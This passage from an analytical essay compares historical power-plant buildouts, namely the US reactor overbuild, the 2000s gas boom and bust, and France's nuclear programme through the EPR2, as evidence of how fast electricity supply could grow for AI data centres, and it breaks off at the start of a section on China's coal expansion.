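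Construction was fastest just as demand growth collapsed, because utilities had ordered the plants that opened in the mid-1970s in the late 1960s. According to figures from Kaufman and colleagues, installed capacity rose from 369 GW in 1971 to 508 GW in 1975, or 8.3 percent a year. Utilities added 41 GW in 1973 alone, which was 10 percent of the existing fleet and more than twice the annual average of the 1960s. Capacity growth is therefore a misleading measure of demand growth in these years.

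The result was overcapacity. Between 1973 and 1982, the capacity available to utilities at the summer peak rose by 39 percent, while peak demand rose by 21 percent. The reserve margin rose from 21 to 39 percent, though most utilities and commissions thought 20 percent was enough. With a 20 percent margin, the 1982 peak of 415 GW required 498 GW of capacity. The country had 578 GW, a surplus of 80 GW.

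The surplus would have been much larger if utilities had built everything they planned. In 1972 they overestimated their construction for the late 1970s by 25 percent and for the early 1980s by 60 percent.

### Cancelled reactors, a bond default and costs that utilities could not recover

Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors between 1972 and 1983, over twice the number of coal units they cancelled. They had ordered 246 GW of nuclear capacity in total, of which they cancelled about 110 GW, and they placed no new orders after 1978. They had spent almost $10 billion on the abandoned work at 26 sites where spending had reached at least $50 million each.

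Reactors suffered more than coal plants because their costs had risen faster and they took longer to build. In 1982 dollars, excluding interest, a typical reactor cost $430 per kilowatt in 1971 and $1,020 in 1978. For plants due between 1983 and 1987, the median was $1,725 and costs ranged from $840 to $3,540. Designs had become more complex. A typical 1971 plant needed about 2,000 feet of electric cable per megawatt, while plants under construction in the early 1980s needed about 5,000. The wide range of costs also shows that management was partly responsible for the increase. Each site a utility had previously built on reduced the cost of its next reactor by 8 to 10 percent, and many utilities were building their first.

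The best-known failure involved the Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency through which public utilities in Washington State had started building five reactors, only one of which ever ran. The estimated cost of the five rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion. The agency abandoned Units 4 and 5 in January 1982. Eighty-eight utilities had promised to pay for those two reactors whether or not they produced electricity, but in June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that Washington's public utilities had lacked the authority to make that promise. The agency then defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal default in American history at the time. It also stopped work on Unit 1, which was 60 percent complete after an investment of $2.1 billion, according to OTA.

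State commissions could limit what private utilities charged customers to the cost of plants that were "used and useful" and to costs that managers had incurred prudently. These tests had rarely mattered while load grew fast enough to absorb every new plant. In 1985 New York's commission barred the Long Island Lighting Company from charging customers for about $1.4 billion that it had spent imprudently on its Shoreham reactor, which never entered commercial service. Across the country, commissions disallowed more than $10 billion of reactor costs during the 1980s. Public Service Company of New Hampshire, the main owner of the Seabrook reactor, went bankrupt in 1988.

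Commissions had less drastic choices, and Kaufman and colleagues tested several of them on a hypothetical utility with average finances. If the commission excluded the newest and most expensive plant from rates entirely, the utility could not pay its creditors. If it excluded the oldest and least efficient plants, the utility stayed financially strong, but customers paid almost as much as if nothing had been excluded. Charging customers for every plant was also risky, because higher prices reduce sales and so increase the surplus. Kaufman and colleagues doubted that this "death spiral" would run to its end, because most customers cut their use by a smaller percentage than the price rises.

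Disallowances changed what a new plant was worth to a utility. Under rate-of-return regulation, a company allowed to earn one percentage point more than its cost of capital gains at most $10 million a year on a $1 billion plant. Over 30 years that is worth about $100 million today. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the commission will disallow the whole plant:

0.9 × $100 million − 0.1 × $1,000 million = −$10 million

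The plant is no longer worth building, even though it will probably succeed. Utilities now had a reason to delay construction, instead of the incentive to overbuild that Averch and Johnson had described.

Investors reached the same conclusion. In 1970 almost 80 percent of utilities had bonds in the top two rating classes, but by the early 1980s less than a quarter did. In 1981 the average utility's stock sold for 70 percent of the accounting value of its assets, so issuing shares to pay for a new plant reduced the value of existing shares.

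Utilities therefore stopped ordering large plants and began to prefer low forecasts. Hudson explains that a forecast slightly below the likely outcome relieved pressure from commissions to commit to plants with long lead times. If demand turned out higher, a utility could quickly build a gas plant or buy power, and by the 1990s the industry was relying on this. Utilities also waited because they were unsure whether they would keep their monopolies. Companies had planned to add 43 GW between 1995 and 1999 but built only 18 GW, according to *GridWise*, a federal laboratory study (Kannberg, Chassin and colleagues, 2003). By 2000 the national reserve margin for the summer peak had fallen to about 17 percent.

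### The gas boom

Most of the companies that filled the gap were merchant generators. Congress and federal regulators had opened the market to them in stages. A 1978 law required utilities to buy power from certain small independent plants. In 1987 Congress repealed a ban on burning gas in new power plants, and in 1992 it allowed companies to own plants and sell wholesale power without becoming regulated utilities. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the owners of transmission lines to carry competitors' electricity on the same terms as their own. Several states also required or encouraged their utilities to sell their plants.

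Combined-cycle plants suited these companies. Two standard gas turbines of about 170 MW each and one steam turbine made a plant of roughly 500 MW. It turned more than half of its fuel's energy into electricity, compared with a third in an average steam plant. A few manufacturers produced the turbines in series and shipped them nearly complete. Developers ordered turbines before choosing a site to get an earlier place on the manufacturers' waiting lists. Permits for a combined-cycle plant usually took a year, and construction took about two more. A plain gas turbine, used for a few hundred hours a year at peak demand, took about one year to build.

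Kannberg and colleagues put the average cost of new capacity at $600 per kilowatt, or $300 million for a plant of this size. Developers raised much of that through project finance, in which a separate company owned a single plant and borrowed against its future income. If the project failed, the lenders could take the plant but had little claim on the developer's other assets. A developer with limited money could therefore build many plants at once. Banks were willing to lend after shortages drove wholesale prices extraordinarily high in the Midwest in 1998 and in California in 2000.

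EIA's figures for net summer capacity show the result.

| Year | Gas capacity at year-end (GW) | Net increase (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 195 | – |
| 2000 | 220 | 24 |
| 2001 | 253 | 33 |
| 2002 | 313 | 60 |
| 2003 | 355 | 43 |
| 2004 | 371 | 16 |
| 2005 | 383 | 12 |

In 2002, the peak year, gas capacity grew by an amount equal to 7 percent of the whole American generating fleet. That was about the pace of the 1960s in percentage terms and more than three times as fast in gigawatts. This pace lasted only one year, and the whole fleet grew by about 4 percent a year from 2000 to 2004.

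In its 2024 study of AI scaling, Epoch AI cites this boom as a precedent for fast expansion, saying that the United States installed "a net 250 GW" of gas from 2000 to 2010, an average of 25 GW a year. EIA's data show a smaller net increase of 187 GW, from 220 GW at the end of 2000 to 407 GW at the end of 2010. Starting a year earlier, to include plants that opened in 2000, gives 212 GW over eleven years. Either count gives a net average of about 19 GW a year. Epoch AI's 250 GW is closer to EIA's gross figure of 237 GW, which does not subtract the old plants that closed.

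An average over the decade describes the boom poorly. Companies added 45 GW a year from 2001 to 2003, but less than 5 GW a year from 2006 to 2010. The earlier rate is a better measure of how fast American industry could add gas plants at that time, because the later rate reflects a lack of buyers.

### The bust

A merchant gas plant earns the difference between the price of electricity and the cost of the gas it burns. An efficient combined-cycle plant of this period used about 7 million British thermal units of gas for each megawatt-hour, so its margin was:

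margin per megawatt-hour = electricity price − 7 × gas price per million British thermal units

Suppose electricity sells for $35 per megawatt-hour. With gas at $2.25 per million Btu, close to the 1999 average, a plant's margin over fuel is $19.25 per megawatt-hour. A 500 MW plant that runs 7,000 hours a year then earns $67 million a year, an excellent return on a $300 million investment. With gas at $5.50, the 2003 average, fuel costs $38.50 per megawatt-hour and the plant loses money whenever it runs. In practice, electricity prices rose with gas prices in many regions, which protected some of the margin. But too many gas plants were competing to sell, and coal and nuclear plants could undercut them for most of the day.

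The new plants therefore stood idle much of the time. Combined-cycle plants had an average capacity factor of about one-third in 2003. Between 2000 and 2005, the country's gas capacity rose by 74 percent, or 163 GW, while its gas-fired generation rose by 27 percent, equivalent to about 18 GW of continuous output. Some new plants also replaced the output of older gas plants, so the rise in generation understates how much the new plants ran.

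Lenders had already become nervous after Enron, the largest energy trader, collapsed in December 2001 in an accounting scandal. NRG Energy, Mirant and PG&E's merchant subsidiary, National Energy Group, went bankrupt in 2003. Calpine, which had built more combined-cycle plants than anyone else, went bankrupt in December 2005 with more than $20 billion of debt. Some developers gave plants to their banks. The plants kept supplying power under new owners, who had paid much less for them.

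Turbine makers cut production when the orders stopped. General Electric, the largest, shipped about 300 gas turbines in 2002 and fewer than half as many in 2004. Manufacturers remembered that collapse and were later slow to expand, which contributed to the turbine shortage of the 2020s.

Weak demand made the surplus worse. Around 2000, some merchant companies expected demand to grow by 3 percent a year or more for the next few years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand*. NERC projected 1.9 percent a year for the next decade. Generation grew 1.3 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, and 0.8 percent a year over the whole decade. Many developers had also expected their efficient plants to replace old ones, which would have worked if gas had stayed cheap. Each company tended to assess its own project as if few competitors would build, and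 there was no central planner to add up the projects.

### The internet and electricity demand

One argument for expecting faster growth was that computers would need enormous amounts of power. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8 percent of American electricity, and computers of all kinds about 13 percent. They expected the digital economy to use half of the grid's output within about a decade. Executives, investment analysts and politicians repeated the figures.

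Jonathan Koomey, then at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and his colleagues checked the calculation and found that it assumed far too much power for almost every kind of equipment and counted some that had little to do with the internet. They estimated that the internet used about 1 percent of the nation's electricity, roughly one-eighth of the original figure, and that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3 percent. The internet was never likely to use half of the nation's electricity, and data centers used about 1.5 percent in 2006.

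The direction of the forecast was right. Electricity use by data centers roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, according to Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*. The industry then paid more attention to efficiency, and the growth slowed until consumption hardly changed between 2010 and 2018. Koomey and colleagues divide the problem into two quantities:

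electricity use = number of computations × energy per computation

The energy efficiency of computers doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000. At that rate, the number of computations can grow 54 percent a year without using more electricity. After 2000, efficiency doubled about every 2.6 years, which offsets growth of only 31 percent a year. A forecast that extrapolates either computation or efficiency and holds the other fixed can therefore be wrong several-fold within a decade. Electricity use will still rise fast if computation grows faster than efficiency improves, so the failure of the 1999 forecast does not show that later ones are wrong.

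### What a growth rate leaves out

By 1973, the causes of growth in electricity demand showed warning signs. Power plant efficiency had been flat for more than ten years, the largest generating units were unreliable, and the real price of electricity had stopped falling. But demand had grown steadily and forecasts had been accurate for more than a decade, and nothing in that record suggested that growth could slow to 2 percent a year.

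The changing relationship between electricity use and the economy was another warning to forecasters. Kaufman and colleagues calculated that electricity use grew three times as fast as the economy in 1954–58, twice as fast in 1969–73 and at about the same rate in 1979–82. Koomey's *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP* shows that electricity use kept pace with the economy until the mid-1990s, then began to fall behind. A forecaster who assumed that the ratio from one period would hold in the next would have overestimated growth in electricity use. The merchant companies that expected growth of 3 percent around 2000 therefore repeated the utilities' error on a smaller scale.

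The gas boom is better evidence about supply. Merchant generators built 60 GW in 2002, even though two of the six conditions for a fast expansion, assured recovery of costs and a large repeat buyer, were largely missing. Standard turbines, fairly quick permits, willing lenders and great confidence in future demand were enough. This suggests that a power system can expand quickly without a regulated monopoly or a state planner.

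But the developers added power plants to a system that already had pipelines and transmission lines, and they chose sites where the two met. Kannberg and colleagues found that transmission grew more slowly than generation throughout these years. The boom therefore shows how fast companies could add plants to a network with room for them, but it is weak evidence of how fast they could have expanded the network itself.

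The two episodes also differ in who paid for the mistakes. Customers bore much of the cost of the utilities' surplus, and shareholders bore the part that commissions disallowed. After 2002, shareholders and lenders took most of the losses directly. That protected customers from paying for idle plants, but it also made the speed of construction depend on investors who had not yet lost money this way.

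## France, 1974 to 1999: one state utility and a repeated reactor design

Between 1977 and 1999, the French state utility Électricité de France (EDF) connected 58 nuclear reactors to the grid, all of them pressurized water reactors based on American designs. Nuclear plants produced about 8 percent of French electricity in 1974 and about 75 percent in 1990. EDF was the sole buyer and ordered reactors in batches, whereas the American gas boom consisted of hundreds of separate projects by competing companies. EDF kept ordering reactors for years after demand had slowed.

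### The choice of reactor and the Messmer plan

In the 1960s France had two rival nuclear organizations. The Commissariat à l'Énergie Atomique (CEA), the state's atomic research agency, made plutonium for weapons. It favored reactors that used natural uranium as fuel, graphite to slow the neutrons and gas to carry away the heat, partly because operators could remove fuel rods for their plutonium while the reactor was running. EDF, which the state had formed in 1946 out of some 1,400 nationalized companies, wanted cheap electricity. Chalmers's *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* describes how EDF came to prefer the pressurized water reactor of the American company Westinghouse. This type uses ordinary water under high pressure as its coolant and needs enriched uranium. A joint committee of the two organizations studied American plants for two years, and EDF concluded that the Westinghouse reactor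 would be about 20 percent cheaper even after paying for enrichment. The CEA disputed the figures. EDF's own workers feared for their jobs and went on strike in 1969 to defend the French design.

France settled on a proven reactor shortly before it needed many of them. President Charles de Gaulle had wanted a French design. After he resigned in 1969, his successor, Georges Pompidou, let EDF go ahead with two Westinghouse-type reactors at Fessenheim, near the German border, and in 1972 the government formally ended the gas-graphite program. EDF also ordered two reactors of a General Electric design to keep its suppliers competing, but dropped them by 1976.

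When the oil embargo began in October 1973, France met about 70 percent of its energy needs with imported oil and, unlike Britain and West Germany, had little coal. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, stresses that senior engineers in the government, EDF and the CEA had already agreed on a large nuclear program. The oil shock made their proposal a national priority. In March 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced, without a parliamentary vote, that EDF would order about 13 GW of reactors within two years. Chalmers counts 16 reactors ordered in 1974, totaling 14.4 GW, while Grubler counts six. The counts probably differ because one uses the date EDF signed a multi-year contract and the other uses the date each reactor became a firm order.

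The long-term goal commonly attributed to the Messmer plan was about 80 nuclear plants by 1985 and 170 by 2000. EDF had connected 37 pressurized water reactors by the end of 1985 and 58 by the end of 1999, about a third of the second target. The targets were hard to reconcile even with the official forecasts of the time. Eighty 0.9 GW reactors running at a 70 percent capacity factor would have generated about 440 TWh a year. PEON, the government's advisory commission on nuclear power, had forecast in 1973 that the whole country would need only 400 TWh in 1985. France had no use for that many reactors, so the shortfall is poor evidence that EDF could not build fast enough.

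### How fast nuclear capacity and output grew

The sizes, starting dates and average construction times in this table come from Grubler. The connection dates come from the International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor records.

| Series | Reactors | Size (GW) | First construction start | Average years to build | Connected to the grid | GW connected per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 0.9 | 1971 | 5.3 | 1977–79 | 1.8 |
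| CP1 | 18 | 0.9 | 1974 | 5.4 | 1980–85 | 2.7 |
| CP2 | 10 | 0.9 | 1976 | 5.6 | 1981–87 | 1.3 |
| P4 | 8 | 1.3 | 1977 | 6.5 | 1984–86 | 3.5 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1.3 | 1979 | 7.5 | 1986–93 | 2.0 |
| N4 | 4 | 1.5 | 1984 | 10.5 | 1996–99 | 1.5 |

The series overlapped, so the country's total was higher than the figure in any single row. From 1980 to 1984, EDF connected 27 reactors totaling about 25 GW, or 5 GW a year. In the peak year, 1981, it connected eight reactors with about 7 GW of capacity. The average reactor took 76 months from the start of construction to its first connection, compared with 108 months for a sample of American reactors.

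Generation shows the effect on the system better than capacity does. The figures below are International Energy Agency statistics, rounded. The last column divides the nuclear output added in an average year by the average of total French generation at the start and end of the period:

nuclear growth = nuclear output added per year ÷ average total generation

| Period | Nuclear output (TWh) | Added per year | Total generation (TWh) | Nuclear growth as share of total |
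|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best five years, 1980–85 | 61 to 224 | 33 TWh | 258 to 344 | 11% a year |
| Best ten years, 1979–89 | 40 to 304 | 26 TWh | 241 to 405 | 8% a year |

Both periods leave out the wait before the first reactors opened. The first reactor of the CP1 series, which EDF ordered under the Messmer plan, began supplying the grid in March 1980, six years after the plan was announced. Until then, growth in nuclear output came mainly from six reactors ordered before the plan. From 1974 to 1984, nuclear output grew from about 15 to 191 TWh, adding the equivalent of about 7 percent of total generation each year. This figure is better for forecasting what a new program can achieve within a decade of the decision to start it.

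France's total electricity generation grew more slowly than its nuclear fleet. It rose by 5.9 percent a year from 1980 to 1985, compared with 8.6 percent a year in the United States in the 1950s. About half of the new nuclear output added to the total, and the rest replaced electricity from other sources, mostly oil and coal. Replacing a plant is easier in several ways than adding one, because the customers and much of the network already exist. France is therefore good evidence of how fast a country can build reactors, but weaker evidence of how fast it can expand its entire supply.

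### One customer and a small group of suppliers

EDF was the only buyer of large reactors in France, and it did the engineering itself. It had thousands of engineers who managed construction, checked quality and controlled suppliers' costs. An American utility usually hired an outside firm to design and build its plant, often under a contract that covered the firm's costs plus a fee. EDF's head, Marcel Boiteux, later recalled how it responded to engineers' proposals for improvements: "this will be for the next series, but right now, we change nothing." Crews at later sites in a series could then repeat the work done at earlier ones.

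The Westinghouse license gave EDF a design that American utilities had already tested. The first reactors copied the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, and later ones followed North Anna in Virginia. Framatome, the manufacturer that held the license, had opened two large factories by 1975, including Saint-Marcel, which made heavy components such as pressure vessels and steam generators. A 9,000-ton forging press produced four or five identical vessel shells a year. Framatome could justify equipment of this size because EDF ordered five or six reactors a year in the late 1970s. Alsthom made the turbines and generators, and the CEA's subsidiary COGEMA managed the fuel.

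The people who ran these organizations knew one another well. Most belonged to one of two elite bodies of state engineers, a few hundred people in all, who moved between ministries, EDF, the CEA and the manufacturers. They met at PEON, which made the main decisions, and the government then endorsed them. Grubler, following earlier historians, considers this small number of decision-makers the main reason for the program's speed. It also left few people in a position to question the demand forecasts.

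Repeating a reactor design makes it more likely that many reactors will share a fault, which may not appear until much later. In December 2021 EDF found cracks near pipe welds at one of the four N4 reactors, then similar cracks at other reactors with the same pipe layout. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in France* attributes part of the 2022 fall in French nuclear output to the resulting inspections and repairs, along with maintenance delayed by the pandemic and strikes. Output that year was 282 TWh, compared with a ten-year average of 395 TWh.

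### Sites, money and local taxes

EDF kept a list of sites it had examined in advance and put two, four or six reactors on each. Until 1979 it did not have to assess the environmental impact of individual sites. Local public inquiries lasted a few weeks, and their results didn't bind the government. EDF, the CEA and government experts settled safety requirements among themselves, in near-total secrecy. France created an independent nuclear regulator only in 2006. Because the rules were stable, EDF rarely had to rebuild a half-finished plant to meet a new requirement, as American utilities often did. But the public had to trust officials who wanted the program to succeed.

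The reactors cost about 400 billion francs at 1993 prices, before interest. EDF paid half out of its own revenue, the state contributed 8 percent and lenders provided 42 percent. Because the state owned EDF and approved its electricity prices, EDF could count on its customers to cover its half, and lenders saw little risk in their loans. The debt still grew uncomfortably large. By 1988 EDF owed 233 billion francs in medium- and long-term debt, or 1.8 times its annual sales. A private American utility with that much debt relative to its sales would have had great difficulty borrowing for its next plant.

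Communities near the plants also received money from a business tax, which was based largely on the value of a company's equipment and went to the local authorities where the equipment stood. The tax on a power station worth billions of francs could fund roads, sports halls and swimming pools in a village of a few hundred people. Chalmers considers these payments one of the main reasons local authorities were willing to accept reactors.

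### The protests

The program met resistance. In February 1975 about 400 scientists signed a public appeal against building the plants before people understood the risks. The Socialist Party and the trade union close to it supported the opposition. In July 1977 tens of thousands of demonstrators marched on Creys-Malville, near Lyon, the site of Superphénix, a fast breeder reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. Riot police fired grenades, one of which killed a young teacher, Vital Michalon. The movement then lost strength, partly because of the violence and partly, in Grubler's view, because its supporters saw that nothing they did would change the policy.

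Opponents' one clear success was at Plogoff, on the western tip of Brittany. The local council refused to hold the public inquiry into the planned plant in 1980, so the authorities held it in vans guarded by riot police, and weeks of clashes followed. The government approved the plant anyway, but the Socialist candidate, François Mitterrand, won the presidency in 1981 and canceled it. He had also promised to stop ordering reactors until the country had held a debate and a referendum. Parliament debated for two days, but the referendum never took place.

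The lack of early legal barriers probably helped the French program more than public enthusiasm did. American opponents could delay reactors in court, as the Calvert Cliffs case had shown, but French opponents had few such opportunities. By the time they had a sympathetic president, EDF had connected more than 20 reactors and was building many others.

### Did reactors become more expensive with experience?

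EDF expected each series to be cheaper than the last, because the reactors were larger and the builders more experienced. France published little about the actual costs until 2000, and economists still disagree about how they changed.

Grubler worked from EDF's total construction spending for each year from 1972 to 1998, which two official French reports had published. These totals did not show how much EDF had spent on each reactor. He therefore estimated how much construction work EDF had completed each year, from the starting and connection dates and an assumed pattern of spending that rises to a peak and then falls. The cost per kilowatt followed from a simple division:

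cost per kilowatt = construction spending in the year ÷ kilowatts' worth of work completed in the year

In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, Grubler (2010) estimated reactor costs by dividing each year's spending by the amount of capacity built that year. For example, if three 1 GW reactors each complete 20 percent of their construction in a year, that counts as 0.6 GW, so spending of 3 billion francs would imply a cost of 5,000 francs per kilowatt. In 1998 francs, he estimated about 4,200 per kilowatt in 1974, 7,000 in 1984, 10,000 in 1990 and 14,500 for the N4 reactors of the 1990s. By his estimate, the last reactors were about 3.5 times as expensive as the first, and the ratio stayed between 3 and 4.2 when he assumed other spending patterns and dates. He called this "negative learning by doing" and blamed the move to larger reactors, the replacement of Westinghouse components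 with French ones and, above all, the new N4 design. He considered safety improvements a minor cause.

In 2012 the Cour des Comptes, the national audit office, published the actual construction costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used the audit office's figures for 29 pairs of reactors, in 2010 euros and excluding interest. The averages below weight each pair in a series equally.

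| Series | Average cost per kW | Cheapest pair | Most expensive pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | €874 | €836 | €899 |
| CP1 | €1,066 | €822 | €1,247 |
| CP2 | €1,124 | €978 | €1,253 |
| P4 | €1,276 | €1,129 | €1,531 |
| P'4 | €1,219 | €1,083 | €1,358 |
| N4 | €1,443 | €1,251 | €1,635 |

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque report that the cost of French reactors rose 1.5-fold between the first pair, at Fessenheim, and the last, at Civaux. This comparison makes the rise look slightly smaller, because the other pair in the last series, N4, at Chooz, cost almost twice as much as Fessenheim. The average cost rose 65 percent from the first series to the last. They also report that the cost of American reactors rose sevenfold.

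Escobar Rangel and Lévêque then tried to separate the causes with a regression, which estimated how cost varied with reactor size, construction time, experience and two indicators of reliable and safe operation. They measured experience in three ways, counting all reactors built so far, those of the same size and those of the same type. Size, time and total experience had risen together, so an ordinary regression could not distinguish their effects. The researchers combined the overlapping variables into a few common trends and kept the two that best predicted cost. They found that cost per kilowatt rose with size and total experience but fell by about 0.6 percent for each earlier reactor of the same type. Reactors with better safety indicators cost more, contrary to Grubler's view that safety had little to do with the increase.

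The directions of these effects are more credible than their magnitudes. The coefficients for size and total experience alone imply that the Civaux pair should have cost 3.3 times as much per kilowatt as Fessenheim, but it cost 1.5 times as much. The summary of the published article, *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2015), reports an even stronger effect of size, with cost rising 1.31 percent for every 1 percent increase in capacity. These causes cannot be separated reliably with only 29 pairs, all built by one company in roughly increasing order of size.

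Costs at individual plants offer simpler evidence that repeating a design helped. The second pair of P4 reactors at Paluel cost 24 percent less per kilowatt than the first, and Civaux cost 23 percent less than Chooz. Part of each drop may reflect the one-time cost of designing a new series, but a builder avoids repeating that cost only by reusing the design. Site conditions also mattered. The CP1 reactors at Gravelines cost about 30 percent less than those at Tricastin, although EDF built them at almost the same time. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, compared France with the United States and found that experience reduced costs only when the same engineering firm built the same model again. Standardization also shortened construction, which saved more money.

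The audit office's figures are better evidence of how much costs rose, because they record what EDF spent on each pair of reactors. Grubler's early estimates match them, but his later ones are much too high. His method is weakest for the N4 reactors, because EDF was then completing only 0.1 to 0.2 GW of construction a year, so a small error in timing could change the result greatly. His totals also included interest, but that explains little of the difference. At 5 percent a year after inflation, interest adds about 14 percent to the cost of a reactor that takes 5.3 years to build and 31 percent to one that takes 10.5 years. Including it would raise the audit office's estimate of the increase from 65 percent to only about 90 percent.

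Both sides agree that the French program as a whole did not make reactors cheaper, but they disagree about whether it could have. If Escobar Rangel and Lévêque are right, EDF lost much of the benefit of experience each time it moved to a larger reactor, and might have kept costs roughly level by continuing to build the 0.9 GW design.

### Too many reactors

French planners overestimated demand, as American utilities had, but they had fewer reasons to stop building reactors. The PEON commission forecast demand of about 400 TWh in 1985, 33 percent above the actual figure of about 300 TWh. Its forecast for 2000 was 750 TWh, 74 percent above the actual 430 TWh.

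By the early 1980s EDF could see that the reactors under construction would exceed the country's needs. In 1982 and 1983 the new government cut a planned order of nine reactors to six. An internal review then concluded that demand did not justify any more reactors, but that some orders were desirable to keep the industry alive. EDF reduced its orders to about two a year, and after 1986 it ordered only two more. It spread out the remaining work to preserve jobs and skills, which helps explain why the last reactors took so long to build. Creusot-Loire, an industrial group that owned much of Framatome, went bankrupt in 1984, though mostly for reasons other than the drop in reactor orders.

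EDF finished almost every reactor it had started, while American utilities canceled many of theirs. To find customers for the power, EDF promoted electric heating, which builders installed in two-thirds of new French homes. This raised sales, but mostly in winter. The gap between the lowest and highest load within a day grew from about 27 GW in 1978 to 45 GW in the mid-1990s and 61 GW in early 2009. Most of a reactor's cost is fixed, so it is most economical at full power all year. EDF's engineers added control rods that let the reactors change their output during the day, which worked well technically but left expensive plants partly idle.

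In 2000 France's 63 GW of nuclear capacity produced about 400 TWh, a capacity factor of 72 percent. At 90 percent, which is typical of plants that run continuously, the same reactors would have produced almost 500 TWh. Because of this idle capacity, each unit of electricity had to cover about 25 percent more of the construction cost.

EDF sold much of the surplus abroad. France had been a net importer of electricity for most of the 1970s, but later exported about 77 TWh a year more than it imported, roughly the output of 11 of its 58 reactors. Export revenue and the end of construction helped EDF reduce its debt to about two-thirds of its annual sales by 1998. Overcapacity did less damage than in the United States, partly because neighboring countries were connected to the French grid and willing to buy.

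The surplus also ended the expansion. For two decades, France had little reason to order more reactors, and the factories and crews that had built one every few months had almost no work.

### Flamanville 3 and the plan for six more

EDF started building one more reactor in 2007, at Flamanville in Normandy. It was an EPR, a larger and more complex type that French and German companies had developed together. EDF planned to spend €3.3 billion and finish in 54 months. The reactor first supplied the grid in December 2024, 17 years after construction began, and reached full power on December 14, 2025, according to EDF's *Update on the Flamanville EPR* (2025). EDF puts the cost at €13.2 billion, or about €8,000 per kilowatt. The Cour des Comptes puts it at €23.7 billion, including financing.

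*Lessons From France's Nuclear Program*, by the Washington think tank ITIF, attributes the failure to the loss of conditions that had made the earlier program fast. EDF had not begun a reactor since 1991, and most of the experienced workers had left. Builders started before the design was complete, made more than 7,000 changes and demolished some of what they had built. Inspectors found faulty steel in the reactor vessel, and 33 of the 148 welds they checked in one system needed repair. EDF and the construction manager, Areva, fought over who should pay. France still had a state utility and a government that supported nuclear power, but these were not enough to prevent the failure.

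In February 2022 President Emmanuel Macron announced six reactors of a simplified type, the EPR2, with an option for eight more. EDF would build them in pairs at three existing plants: Penly, Gravelines and Bugey. EDF is trying to restore much of the earlier method in this program. It has cut the number of pipe types from 437 to 256 and the number of door types from 294 to 89, and it intends to keep the design fixed after the first pair. It hopes the third pair will cost over a quarter less than the first.

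The estimated cost of the six EPR2 reactors rose from €51.7 billion in 2022 to €67.4 billion in 2023, and EDF (2025) then raised it to €72.8 billion in 2020 prices. In November 2026 the Cour des Comptes put it at €84 billion in 2025 prices, so most of that last increase is inflation (World Nuclear News, *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns*, 2026). The reactors will have a capacity of about 10 GW, so at EDF's estimate they would cost about €7,300 per kilowatt in 2020 prices. That is four to five times as much as the N4 reactors after adjusting for inflation, if EDF stays within its budget.

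EDF has also delayed the first reactor's planned opening from 2035 to 2038, with the others due to follow every 12 to 18 months until about 2044. Preparatory work at Penly began in 2024, and the government authorized similar work at Gravelines in August 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Second EPR site authorised for site preparations*, 2026). Construction of the first reactors is due to start in 2027. An October 2026 review of the project's readiness concluded that it was on track, and EDF still expected to make its final investment decision by the end of the year (Deye, *EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie*, 2026).

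Even on schedule, this would be slow by the standards of the 1980s.

| | Messmer plan | EPR2 program |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to first new reactor on the grid | 6 years | 16 years |
| Capacity connected per year | 5 GW (1980–84) | 1.4 GW (2038–44) |
| Nuclear output added per year, as share of total generation | 11% (1980–85) | about 2% |

The last figure compares the new reactors' output, at an assumed capacity factor of 80 percent, with the 570 TWh that France generated in 2024.

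Financing is also more complicated because EDF, which could once rely on prices that the state set to cover its costs, now sells in a European market. The government has offered a subsidized loan for 60 percent of the cost and a guaranteed price of up to €100 per megawatt-hour for 40 years. Both need approval from the European Commission, which opened an investigation in March 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *EC launches investigation into French nuclear funding plans*, the Commission accepts that the project is necessary but doubts that EDF would still have enough reason to control its costs. The Cour des Comptes warned that EDF would need considerably more money if electricity sold for less than €70 per megawatt-hour. French wholesale prices have mostly been below that level over the past decade, at €55 to €65.

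France today has a single buyer, prepared sites and state support. It lacks a finished design that crews have already built several times and a workforce with recent experience. Until recently, it also lacked growing demand. Macron now hopes AI will provide that demand, and in early December 2026 he promised eight more large reactors to attract data centers (Guyot, 2026, *Pour alimenter les géants de l'IA, Emmanuel Macron promet 8 nouveaux réacteurs*).

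New reactors will not be ready for data centers that open before 2038, but France already has a surplus of electricity. Its net exports in 2024 were 90 TWh, equal to about 10 gigawatts supplied continuously and more than the 70 TWh or so that the six planned reactors would produce each year. The surplus is smallest on cold winter evenings, when millions of French homes turn on the electric heating that EDF once promoted to use up its extra output. Data centers that rely on the surplus might have to reduce their load at those times.

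## China, 2002 to 2015: coal plants at up to a hundred gigawatts a year

Between 2002 and 2007 China doubled its generating capacity and electricity output, mostly with coal plants. Whereas France had relied on one state utility that controlled its suppliers and schedule, China had five large state-owned groups, many smaller companies and some thirty provincial governments competing to build. From 2004 the central government spent much of its effort trying to slow them down.

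### The yearly figures

China had about 315 GW of capacity at the end of 2000. *Integrating Renewable Energy Into Power Systems in China* (Kahrl and Wang, 2015) estimates that the country added 1,060 GW between 2000 and 2014, which implies that it had 310 to 320 GW in 2000. The International Atomic Energy Agency lists only 299 GW for that year, but this is probably the figure for the end of 1999.

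Most of the later capacity figures come from the China Electricity Council, an industry association. China Energy Portal publishes translations of the council's statistics in *2008 detailed electricity statistics* and companion pages for other years. The generation figures come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *7-6 Electricity Balance Sheet* and later yearbooks.

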